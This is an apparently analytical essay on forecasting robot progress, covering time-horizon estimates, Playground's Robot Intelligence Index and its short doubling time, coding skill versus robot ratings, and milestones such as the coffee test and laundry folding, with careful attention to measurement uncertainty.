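| 90% | 10.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute | 21 seconds |
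| 99.9% | 6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% makes the horizon 69 times shorter with a constant failure rate and about 200 times shorter with the logistic curve. If k doubles, all the horizons in the middle column double, so a stricter requirement delays a milestone without changing the growth rate. Fortune's figure implies that 89% of one-hour drives had no critical disengagement in July 2025. Raising this to 99% would require 99.5 hours between critical disengagements instead of 8.5. At one doubling every 20 months, the 3.5 doublings needed would take until about mid-2031.

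Researchers disagree about which curve is right, even for software. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant failure rate fits language models fairly well. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

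In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that a time-horizon curve can't establish whether the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose a car has a constant failure rate on every road, but a much higher one in cities than on highways. Most drives that last two hours without a failure will then be on highways, so the average failure rate seems to fall with time, even though the rate on each road stays the same. METR found a similar mix in software tasks. On those of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

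The conversion from failure rates to horizons also assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are no harder than a ten-minute task. Zhao tested this on two language models by doubling the number of steps in a task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task was longer. The assumption is probably safer for driving, where a junction is about as hard on a long trip as on a short one, than for a robot that has to plan a whole chore.

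METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Its software suite had only about 170 tasks in total at the time, and RoboDojo has 18 physical ones. Scoring errors would also have to be far rarer than 1%. Toyota's evaluators and reviewers disagreed roughly 2% of the time, and a test that wrongly failed 2% of successful attempts would put every system's 99% horizon at zero.

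### Human time and physical difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. Software tasks mostly work this way, because longer ones tend to have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. METR found a much weaker relationship for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR considers meaningless, probably because a question about a long video doesn't require more steps.

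Physical tasks can have the same problem. Carrying a box through a warehouse may take a person ten minutes, but most of that is walking with a steady grip. Pushing a plug into a socket takes two seconds but requires precise alignment, and a robot's own gripper may block its view of the socket. People do such tasks quickly because they have good touch and years of practice, so their speed is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a robot.

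In a small example from *Foresight* (2026), one type of policy, trained separately for each task, succeeded in 8% of 40 attempts at a precise Lego task and 50% of 40 attempts at arranging objects. All the attempts involved about the same number of robot movements. If both tasks took a person equally long, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would give a horizon 17 times longer for arranging objects than for Lego.

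The robot's surroundings can matter even more. Epoch AI considers transfer to new settings the main bottleneck for robots. In LIBERO, moving an object by 4 to 12 cm cut X-VLA's success rate from 97.8% to 22.1%. A person would hardly notice the change, but by the same formula it would make the policy's horizon about 340 times shorter.

Standing bottles upright was one of π0.5's two best physical tasks on RoboDojo. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a version of this task in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, and only 6 of 180 trials ended with even one bottle standing. A person at the table could lean forward to reach the bottles, but the robot's arms had to stretch almost fully, and a limit on how far the grippers could tilt left few usable grasps.

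It is also unclear which human time to use. In PhAIL, a person moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 when controlling the robot remotely, so the choice changes the horizon by a factor of four. The choice matters less for a trend if every measurement uses the same reference.

Human time is still useful for comparing similar tasks of different lengths. In Robots' Last Exam, models completed many single steps but few whole jobs, as one would expect if each step adds a chance of failure. Researchers could time people on a range of physical tasks, publish robots' success rates for each, and fit the slope of success against human time separately for carrying, inserting and folding. If the slope for one kind of task were close to zero, a plain success rate would be more informative than a time horizon. METR already excludes benchmarks on which most models have a slope below 0.25.

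### Later attempts

METR's January 2026 caveats include another physical estimate, a time horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet guiding a person through making coffee in a real kitchen with written instructions. It comes from a single session. Claude made three serious mistakes in a task that would take a person about seven minutes, which gives a horizon of 7/3 · ln 2, or 1.6 minutes. With only three failures, the 95% interval runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. The person did all the physical work, so the estimate doesn't cover controlling a robot.

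METR suggested in its 2025 study that even fields with horizons of seconds to minutes may reach days or weeks within five years. It also warned that its benchmarks may favour fields that were about to improve, and that tests that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. For robots, the forecast depends almost entirely on which growth rate applies. Going from one minute to an eight-hour working day requires 8.9 doublings. That would take five years if the horizon doubled every 6.7 months, but nearly 15 years at the rate METR found for driving.

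Leet and colleagues, most of whom work at Robocurve, used METR's method of fitting a trend but not its time-horizon scale. They tested nine language models on six RoboDojo tasks with a two-armed robot. They ran each combination of model and setting 20 times per task, with a limit of 40 actions. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded every trial from video and gave partial credit. Among the record-setting models released between July and October 2026, the average score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days.

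The doubling-time estimate depends partly on the last record, which Gemini 4 Argon set by only 0.13 points. When the researchers resampled the trials, Argon lost that record slightly more than half the time, and in those cases the doubling time was around 42 days.

A score also differs from a time horizon because it can't exceed 100%. Argon scored 48.4%, which can double only once, to 96.8%. Robocurve reported 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, possibly on the same six tasks. If these scores were success rates on tasks of equal length, the rise from 24.2% to 48.4% would equal 1.8 doublings of the horizon under METR's formula, and the rise from 48.4% to 96.8% would equal 5.8.

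## The Robot Intelligence Index and a five-week doubling time

The company Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many simulated and physical robot benchmarks into one rating for each policy. Unlike a score out of 100, a rating has no ceiling. In November 2026, Playground published the strongest attempt so far at a trend line for robots. The company measures progress by the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since the start of September 2026.

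### What an 800-point lead means

A 400-point lead on the index means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, as on the usual Elo scale. A lead of d points therefore gives

odds = 10^(d / 400)

π0 has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, leads the index with 2,051. The difference is about 800 points, or 10² = 100 to 1, and Playground's more exact figure is 104 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out eight days before Astra, is at 50 to 1. Together the two models raised the top rating by 281 points. Since 10^(281/400) is about 5, the leader's odds against π0 rose fivefold in eight days.

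Odds of 104 to 1 apply to whole benchmarks, not single trials. They mean that if Astra and π0 both took one of these benchmarks, Astra would get the higher score about 99% of the time. Like RoboArena's ratings, the odds don't indicate how much higher, or how often either policy succeeds. π0 is also easy to beat by now. Nvidia reports that π0 completed 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of trials in three groups of RoboLab tasks.

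Robot benchmarks don't all test the same policies, but this kind of rating can link them through shared opponents, much as RoboArena links policies that have never been compared directly. If A has odds of 4 to 1 against B on one benchmark, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C on another, the rating gives A odds of 12 to 1 against C. In rating points, A's lead of 241 over B and B's lead of 191 over C add up to a lead of 432 for A over C.

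Most of Astra's lead over π0 must come from chains like this. Odds of 50 to 1 and 104 to 1 mean outscoring π0 98% and 99% of the time, and telling those rates apart directly would take about 2,200 comparisons for each model. Robotics has far fewer benchmarks than that, so the difference between Fable and Astra must come mainly from their results against stronger, more recent policies.

The chain holds only if B is equally strong on both benchmarks, and robot policies often aren't. When *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compared three leaderboards in June, no policy clearly led all of them. Results on MolmoSpaces, which tests mobile robots as well as fixed arms in simulation, differed greatly from those on the other two. TiPToP, which combines pretrained models with conventional motion planning, did well on MolmoSpaces, while vision-language-action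 models and world action models dominated the others. Benchmarks may also have few policies in common. Nvidia runs all RoboLab tests itself, so few outside policies had results on it, and Spirit's model, then competing for first place on RoboArena, had none.

### Two models in eight days

Playground's figures allow a rough reconstruction of how the leader's odds rose. They grew 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026 and slightly more than ninefold in the three months after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 317 points above that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced on 3 September. Working backwards from 104 to 1 gives this table:

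| Date | Leader's odds against π0 | Rise since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | even | – |
| August 2025 | about 5 to 1 | 5-fold |
| August 2026 | about 11 to 1 | 2.4-fold |
| 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | about 17 to 1 | 1.5-fold |
| 8 November | about 21 to 1 | 1.2-fold |
| 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 50 to 1 | 2.4-fold |
| 17 November (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 104 to 1 | 2.1-fold |

Progress was uneven even before the autumn. The odds doubled about every four months up to August 2025, but the doubling time rose to more than nine months over the following year. From end to end, the odds rose 104-fold in 25 months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. Playground's figure of five months is longer because it comes from a line fitted to all the leaders along the way, most of which were well below the path between those endpoints.

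The five-week figure depends almost entirely on the last two rows, and nobody would have estimated it from the index on 8 November. In the nine weeks between the release of GPT-6 Astra and that date, the odds rose by less than a quarter, a pace at which they would double about every seven months. Starting the line in late August, just before the release, would have given a doubling time of about three months.

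The window's start and end dates also favor a short doubling time, because it opens on 1 September, two days before one large jump, and closes just after two more. Playground presumably chose that date because the pace seemed to change around then, but choosing a starting point after looking at the data tends to make a change in pace look sharper. New flagship models arrive a few at a time, so a twelve-week window can easily contain one more or one fewer than usual.

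The kind of policy at the top has also changed. Most of the jump came from coding agents, and language models now rank first and second. According to Playground, policies built for robots are still improving at about the older, slower pace. The data could therefore show one trend overtaking another instead of a single trend accelerating. If so, the slower trend is little help in predicting where language models will be in a year, and the faster trend is based on only a handful of language models.

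### Gains on tasks that stayed the same

The jump in the rating also appears in ordinary success rates, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of how the index combines its tests. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025 and counted the tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. The share of such tasks rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. These figures are better evidence of an acceleration than the rating is, because they don't depend on π0 or on chains of comparisons.

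Precision tasks contributed a lot. Playground found no measurable progress on them in the year to August, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds from a low starting point. In October, 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reported a test in which GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but completed a round puzzle in only 2.

Tests by other organisations also show rapid improvement, which is hard to explain entirely as an accident of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra on XDOF's physical tasks. Leet and colleagues found a 54-day doubling of scores on six RoboDojo tasks, and that result predates both November models.

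The order at the top is less certain than the jump. Astra's odds against π0 are about twice Fable's, so Astra should outscore Fable about two times in three. It did so on the simulated humanoid, but Fable completed more jobs on the easier version of Robots' Last Exam, as 新浪科技 reported. One reversal in two tests is consistent with the ratings. Dedicated systems can also still outscore Astra. On the RoboDojo-Agent test, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 in October, while WorldScape R²SI, from the robotics company Manifold AI, scored 46.58, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*.

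Combining simulated and physical tests in one rating could hide a bias. If language models benefit more than trained policies from a simulator's pauses and clean depth images, and if simulated tests make up much of the evidence on the new leaders, the leaders' ratings will overstate how well they would do on physical robots. Publishing separate trends for simulated and physical tests would help. XDOF's result is reassuring because it comes entirely from physical robots, but it covers only two models from one company.

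Playground also has a commercial interest in the field seeming to move fast, because that attracts more developers to its leaderboard, where it invites them to have their models evaluated. This is a reason to check its figures, and the XDOF result holds up. The company also openly describes the leading systems as slow and expensive and says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### From outscoring π0 to finishing a task

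A year contains 52/5 = 10.4 doublings at the fast pace and 12/5 = 2.4 at the slow one. The leader's odds against π0 would therefore grow by a factor of

2^10.4 ≈ 1,350 or 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3

The larger number is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were four weeks instead of five, the factor would be about 8,200, and if it were six weeks, the factor would be about 400.

The odds of outscoring π0 don't show how often a robot will complete a task, so Playground converts them into a forecast for RoboDojo-RC, Robocurve's physical test. The best language model now completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks there. Playground expects it to complete about nine in ten after another year at the fast pace, or about a quarter at the slow pace. At the slow pace, each completed task would take roughly 12 minutes and $46 in tokens, compared with 30 minutes and $115 now.

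Playground's forecasts are lower than simple multiplication of the odds would give. A success rate of one in ten means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1,350 gives 150 to 1, or a success rate of 99%, and multiplying them by 5.3 gives a success rate of 37%. The company must therefore assume that the odds of finishing a task rise more slowly than the odds of outscoring a rival, which is sensible because a policy can outscore another by a small margin.

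The published forecasts reveal roughly how much more slowly. Going from one in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of finishing by 81, and going from one in ten to a quarter multiplies them by 3. Both fit the same rule:

rise in odds of finishing ≈ (rise in odds of outscoring π0)^0.6

Under this rule, a tenfold rise in the odds of outscoring π0 goes with a fourfold rise in the odds of finishing a task.

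XDOF's two results can be used to test the exponent. The 317 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra correspond to a 6.2-fold rise in the odds of outscoring, so the rule predicts a threefold rise in the odds of finishing. The success rates that 量子位 reported, 19.6% and 41.2%, give a 2.9-fold rise, close to the prediction.

Other comparisons give different exponents. On the simulated humanoid, Artificial Analysis recorded 43 successes in 100 trials for Fable and 61 for Astra. Astra's odds of finishing were 2.1 times Fable's, and its odds of outscoring π0 were higher by the same factor, so the exponent is about 1. Playground's own five benchmarks give a lower exponent of about 0.37, because the share of mostly solved tasks rose from 25% to 43%, a 2.3-fold increase in odds, while the index odds rose ninefold. A share of mostly solved tasks isn't a success rate, so the lower figure is only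 a rough guide to how slow the conversion might be.

The next table applies all three exponents to the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, starting from a success rate of 10%. The middle column assumes the fast pace lasts three more months and then the slow one returns.

| Exponent | Fast pace for a year | Fast for three months, then slow | Slow pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple multiplication) | 99% | 70% | 37% |
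| 0.6 (fits Playground's forecasts) | 89% | 41% | 23% |
| 0.37 | 62% | 26% | 17% |

With Playground's exponent, the forecast for November 2027 ranges from 23% to 89%, depending only on how long the pace observed over twelve weeks continues. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the range to between 17% and 99%. Forecasters can't yet use the index to predict whether a robot will finish one difficult task in six or almost never fail.

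All of these figures are also calculated as if each of the hardest tasks had the same 10% chance of success today. Suppose instead that there are ten such tasks, and the model completes one 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. The average is still 10%, but multiplying the odds on every task by 81 raises the nine hard ones to only 45% and the average to about 50%, rather than 90%. Results for language models do vary this much between tasks, as they did on the simulated humanoid. Success rates for each task in RoboDojo-RC would show which case is closer to the truth there.

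Playground's forecast of 3 minutes and $12 per completed task at the fast pace accounts only for models failing less often. It may be too pessimistic, because models could also learn to complete tasks in fewer steps. But some attempts now take far longer than three minutes. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision in one test, and took four hours and $55 to put a pen into a holder in another. By comparison, a station that loads parts on a BMW production line has 37 seconds per part. A rating based only on which model scored higher would not reflect improvements in speed unless the benchmark has a time limit.

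### Robot ratings and coding skill

A coding agent's robot rating should depend on how well it codes. If it depended only on that, forecasters could predict robot progress from the long, well-measured record of coding tests. Playground compared 21 language models' index ratings with their average percentiles on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81, so models that code better are usually better at controlling robots.

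The November leaders have higher ratings than the earlier pattern would predict. Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before October and used it to predict the newer models' ratings from their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above its prediction, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival nine times the predicted odds. Fable is 190 points above, which triples the odds. GPT-6.2 Sol is 237 points above, but its rating comes from a single robot benchmark.

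Two pairs of models show the contrast most clearly. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose 317 points. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points.

Percentiles could exaggerate the gap because they record how many other models a model beats, not by how much. A large improvement in coding near the top may therefore raise a model's percentile by only a few points. But Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same coding percentile as GPT-6.2 Astra and is close to the line, as is another new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so something else separates the two leaders from models that code about as well. The choice of coding test also makes little difference. Astra is about 400 to 550 points above the line on every test that lists it, while earlier models typically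 fall within 90 to 160 points of the line.

General ability doesn't account for the gap. When Playground also adjusted for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra was still 362 points above the line and Fable 186. Both stayed above it in every resampling of the earlier models. The resampling covers uncertainty in the line, but not in the two models' ratings, which are only a few weeks old. The Intelligence Index is also a limited control. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says it combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a model could get much better at judging distances and shapes without a matching rise in its score.

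Williams connects GPT-6 Astra's unexpected talent for robotics with a jump in spatial reasoning, which is a plausible explanation. OpenAI had demonstrated that jump with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Playground believes instead that AI companies are now fine-tuning their models specifically for robots, though it concedes that its public results aren't enough to identify the cause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) fits Playground's explanation. It reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into the divisions that build its general models. However, it appeared only three days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so the move probably came too late to affect that model.

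The forecast depends heavily on the explanation. A company that trains a general model on robot tasks for the first time may get a large gain that it can't repeat, and progress would then slow. If companies are only beginning to spend heavily on robot training, more gains of this size could follow. Some may need no training. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed movements proposed by a vision-language-action model before the robot made them, which raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83%.

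Training for robots would also make benchmark scores harder to trust. RoboDojo's tasks have been public since July, and a developer could train on similar ones without intending to cheat. Robots' Last Exam opened after both November models had come out, so its specific jobs are less likely to have influenced their training. Neither model completed any of those jobs with the full robot, but the jobs are much longer than most RoboDojo tasks, so those failures aren't evidence that anyone trained on RoboDojo's tasks.

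### How people in robotics responded

Most outside reactions are about the language models that caused the jump, not the index. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that the biggest past mistake was not believing in AI enough. According to 虎嗅网, Unitree had GPT-6 Astra control a painting robot that could recognise its palette, change colours and clean its brushes, without extra training. Wang expects that robots will be able to tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and thinks GPT-7 could largely solve robot control. Unitree sells robot bodies, so it would benefit if good control software became widely available. Companies that train their own robot policies have more to lose, and one person in the industry told the outlet that many of their founders were panicking.

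Researchers who work on evaluation agree that progress is fast but trust the measurements less. Paxton (2026), who wrote the June comparison of leaderboards, noted on 4 December that it is still very hard to tell reliably what works. Paxton quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because getting a clear result takes so long once models perform fairly well.

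Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) point to a long record of premature forecasts in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. But they think the evidence now favours general-purpose robots, partly because GPT-6 Astra has beaten the best specialised policies at handling objects.

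In their own experiments, the researchers put five recent Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations designed to provoke failures. The models almost always behaved well when given the same situations as text, but as robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A benchmark that scores only whether the requested object arrives could count some of these errors as successes.

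## Making coffee and folding laundry as milestones

Few people can tell what an 800-point lead over π0 means for a robot's abilities, so forecasters often ask when a robot will first do something easy to picture, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or folding a basket of laundry.

### From a prediction to a test

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He expected each robot to master a single task and said, "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post, quotes the interview at length, including his reasons. He said that making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of a person's life. A robot would have to walk to a house, get through the door, take a wrong turn and go back, find the kitchen and work out which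 object might be the coffee machine. Wozniak thought that nobody could program all this and that a robot would have to learn it by watching people. The blogger replied that programmers can handle a complex task if they understand it well enough, as they did with the chess computer Deep Blue.

Wozniak was only predicting failure. The rules for a test came a few years later, from a workshop at the University of Tennessee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written by the workshop participant who proposed the "Wozniak Test", describes them. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home, where it must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in once invited. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee the way the householder likes it, and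 serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder must have no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robotics.

The proposer's argument for choosing coffee was partly economic. A company that only wanted coffee could build a coffee maker into the robot, which would be much cheaper than programming it for every kitchen, so the only affordable way to pass the test would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after practicing in different homes for a week.

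The test's proposer called it a "pons asinorum", an early hurdle that stops those who can't go further, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* later described it as a sign that AGI has arrived. Wozniak has also become more hopeful. Computerworld reports that he would like to design a coffee-making robot, and in Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, he challenged entrepreneurs to build one that could make a perfect cup in his house.

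### Coffee robots so far

As of early December 2026, no robot is known to have passed the workshop's version of the test. Robots have made coffee for years, but each demonstration covered only part of the job. An early system, Robobarista, learned to use appliances partly from instructions that volunteers gave online. Hernandez reports in *This roboservant will learn how to make you coffee* that it took about eight hours to make an espresso. A robot arm in the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* coped with a busy kitchen, much closer to real conditions. But an arm can't come in through the front door, and in the university's picture a person holds the cup while the robot pours, which the workshop's rules would forbid.

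Unfamiliar homes may no longer be the main obstacle to robots making coffee. In September 2026, humanoids made by the company Figure completed more than half of their trials in 30 homes they had never entered, though the chores were tidying, making beds and folding towels. Finding the coffee could be harder than finding toys scattered around a living room, because the coffee is probably behind a cupboard door. The robot must also work the coffee machine, and Epoch AI lists unfamiliar appliance controls among the problems that remain unsolved even for the household tasks that robots do best.

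People often add the condition that the robot must have had no training in making coffee. The workshop's rules only prevent training in the householder's own kitchen, and the proposer relied on cost to discourage training for coffee alone. That argument is weaker now, because companies can train a general policy on any chore by recording people. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoids. A company could collect such recordings in hundreds of kitchens and pass the test with a robot that still couldn't make tea, and the publicity might well be worth the cost.

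Forecasters have bet on the test anyway. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a question about a pass before 2029 stood at 56% with 18 traders, and a similar question for 2035 stood at 92% with eight. Together the prices imply that a robot which hasn't passed by the end of 2028 has a good chance of doing so in the following six years:

(92 − 56) / (100 − 56) ≈ 82%

This works out to about a 25% chance per year. But both prices are old, and there are so few traders that one person can move them a lot.

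Manifold's summary of the test is also looser than the workshop's rules. It requires the robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, pick out the tools and ingredients, and make coffee, but includes nothing about the householder's taste or independence. If a company filmed its robot making coffee in a rented house with its own staff nearby, traders could reasonably disagree about whether the robot had passed.

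### Towels, napkins and jeans

Laundry looks more promising for a trend line, because robots have been folding it for at least 16 years. In 2010 Pieter Abbeel's group at the University of California, Berkeley, used a two-armed research robot called PR2 to fold towels it had never seen. The robot picked up a single towel from a random heap on a table, where it had been dropped, then found its corners, folded it and stacked it. It succeeded in all 50 trials but took about 25 minutes per towel.

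The table compares this with later results. Most of the more recent ones come from Epoch AI's review. The results for Figure's latest model come from 爱范儿's *机器人首次"空手闯进"30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Those for the French start-up Gobano come from DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026).

| Robot | Items | Speed | Success rate | New objects or places |
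|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's PR2 (2010) | Single towels | About 25 minutes each | 50 of 50 | New towels |
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | – | 95% | 50 new items in a new home |
| Physical Intelligence | Harder items, such as jeans | For jeans, at least 10 times slower than a person | 75% | As above |
| Figure, earlier Helix | Towels | About 5 times slower than a person | – | – |
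| DYNA-1 | Napkins | 60% of human speed | 99.4% | Office lobby, car park, exhibition hall |
| DYNA at Monster Laundry | Towels | – | 99% accepted | 10 business clients |
| Figure, Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Towels, as one of three chores | More than 75 seconds each | 56% over all three chores | 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Gobano (November 2026) | White towels | 68% of human throughput | 99.5% | One industrial laundry |

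Success rates were perfect in 2010, much lower in September 2026, and almost perfect two months later, but these changes mostly reflect differences in the tasks rather than in the robots' abilities. The Berkeley robot handled one towel at a time, while Figure's robot had to work in a stranger's home and got no credit for a partly finished job. Gobano's robot handled only white towels during its 18-hour shift.

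The speeds are just as hard to compare. DYNA-1 folded a little over 850 napkins in a 24-hour continuous run, or one about every 100 seconds. Helix 2.5 took somewhat more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration, so it probably spent less time on each item than DYNA-1. Yet DYNA-1 looks much faster relative to people, at 60% of human speed compared with about 20% for Figure's earlier model. At 60%, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which suggests that the fold was elaborate or that the people used for comparison worked slowly. Percentages of human speed are therefore comparable only if people fold the same item in the same way.

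The definition of success also varies. Gobano's founder describes robots that sometimes fail but keep trying until they succeed, so the company's 99.5% may include many towels that needed several attempts. Monster Laundry's 99% is the share of towels that passed a quality check. Even with matching definitions, a difference of 0.1 percentage points means little. DYNA-1's 99.4% corresponds to about five failures in 850 napkins, with a 95% interval of about 98.6% to 99.8%.

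DYNA's work for Monster Laundry is the strongest evidence that towel folding has moved beyond demonstrations. DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels there in three months. At DYNA-1's napkin pace, one robot working around the clock would have folded about 77,000, so the laundry must have used several robots or a faster one. The 24-hour run also needed no human help. But a laundry can give the robot a steady supply of similar towels, while a household basket might hold a fitted sheet, a bra and an inside-out sock. DYNA's newer model, DYNA-1i, has folded shirts of various sizes and fabrics at about 40 an hour, which is a step towards that variety.

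Technique has clearly improved since 2010. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a policy that traces a towel's edge with its thumb, untangles towels from a mixed pile and puts back extra ones it has picked up by mistake. It needed no programmed description of a towel, whereas the Berkeley robot depended on software written to find corners. The same Helix design also sorts packages. A chart of folding speed or success would barely show these advances in generality.

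Folding is also only part of doing the laundry. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) points out that no robot can reliably carry a basket to the machine, sort the clothes, wash them, hang them up, fold them and iron them. Results for one step don't carry over to another. For example, the language model that spread out a real T-shirt got nothing into a simulated washing machine. Results for a fixed arm also don't carry over to a humanoid, which has to move its hips and feet to stay balanced when it reaches across a table.

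A laboratory could get one series of comparable results by repeating the 2010 experiment. It would drop the same kind of towel on a table 50 times, apply the same standard for a good fold, and record the time and outcome of each attempt. At 75 seconds per towel, the folding would take about an hour. The results would at least show how much faster robots have become at that task, but they couldn't show a higher success rate, because it was already 100% in 2010.

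### Thirty rented homes

Figure's September test measured something closer to what a householder wants to know. Its founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing chores there "without any new training". The robots put away toys in the living room, made a bed and folded towels. 爱范儿 reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%). A policy with the same design and the same data on the three chores, but no pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

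腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* describes strict scoring. Depending on the chore, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold every towel and put it in a basket, or pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into place and leave them flat. One safety intervention failed the whole trial. The testers chose objects absent from the training data for the chores and gave each policy the same starting arrangements.

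"Without any new training" means that Figure had not trained the policy in these homes. It had trained the policy on all three chores in other places. The pretraining data probably contained the chores too, though none made up more than 1.9% of the total. Even that share can be a lot of data. Figure reports collecting about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's collection would be about 960 hours. A person who had watched others do a chore for that long would also do it well in an unfamiliar home.

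The sample is large for robotics. If all trials were independent, the 56% would have a margin of error of about five points. But the trials were spread over only 30 homes, about 14 in each, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery floor could spoil several trials. At the extreme, if all the trials in a home succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 18 points. The actual margin is presumably between the two, and either way the pretrained policy was far better than the one without pretraining.

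Outsiders can't check the success rate from the four hours of video that Figure posted. In one clip the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half. At that pace, the 237 successful trials alone would have taken almost six hours. The video shows that the robot can do these chores in many homes, but only Figure knows how the remaining trials went.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, which needed training data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much data on the chores and, in homes it had never seen, matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site. The improvement was in transfer to new homes, which a chart of the two models' success rates would not show. Figure could measure it only because it knew exactly what each model had trained on.

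### Holson's household events

Benjie Holson, the roboticist who believed home robots were 15 years away, proposed a set of household events with bronze, silver and gold tasks. They fall into five categories, and Holson chose them because they seem simple to people but are hard for robots. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence attempted them with versions of its π0.6 model, fine-tuned for each task. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports these results:

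| Event | Gold-medal task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up | Silver, for turning a sock inside out |
| Tools | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Silver, for using a dog-waste bag |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan with a sponge and water | Gold |

The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, and the company didn't count this because using the tool broke the rules. The robot therefore missed both golds partly because of its hands, and better software alone wouldn't have been enough to win them. A forecast based only on improvements in AI models wouldn't have accounted for this.

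The medals look more impressive than the success rates. On average, the policies completed a task in 52% of attempts and made 72% of the progress needed. Physical Intelligence admits that they were often inconsistent. With a 52% chance each time, a team that films five attempts still has a 97% chance of getting at least one success on video. In a household, the robot would leave about half its jobs unfinished or need help with them.

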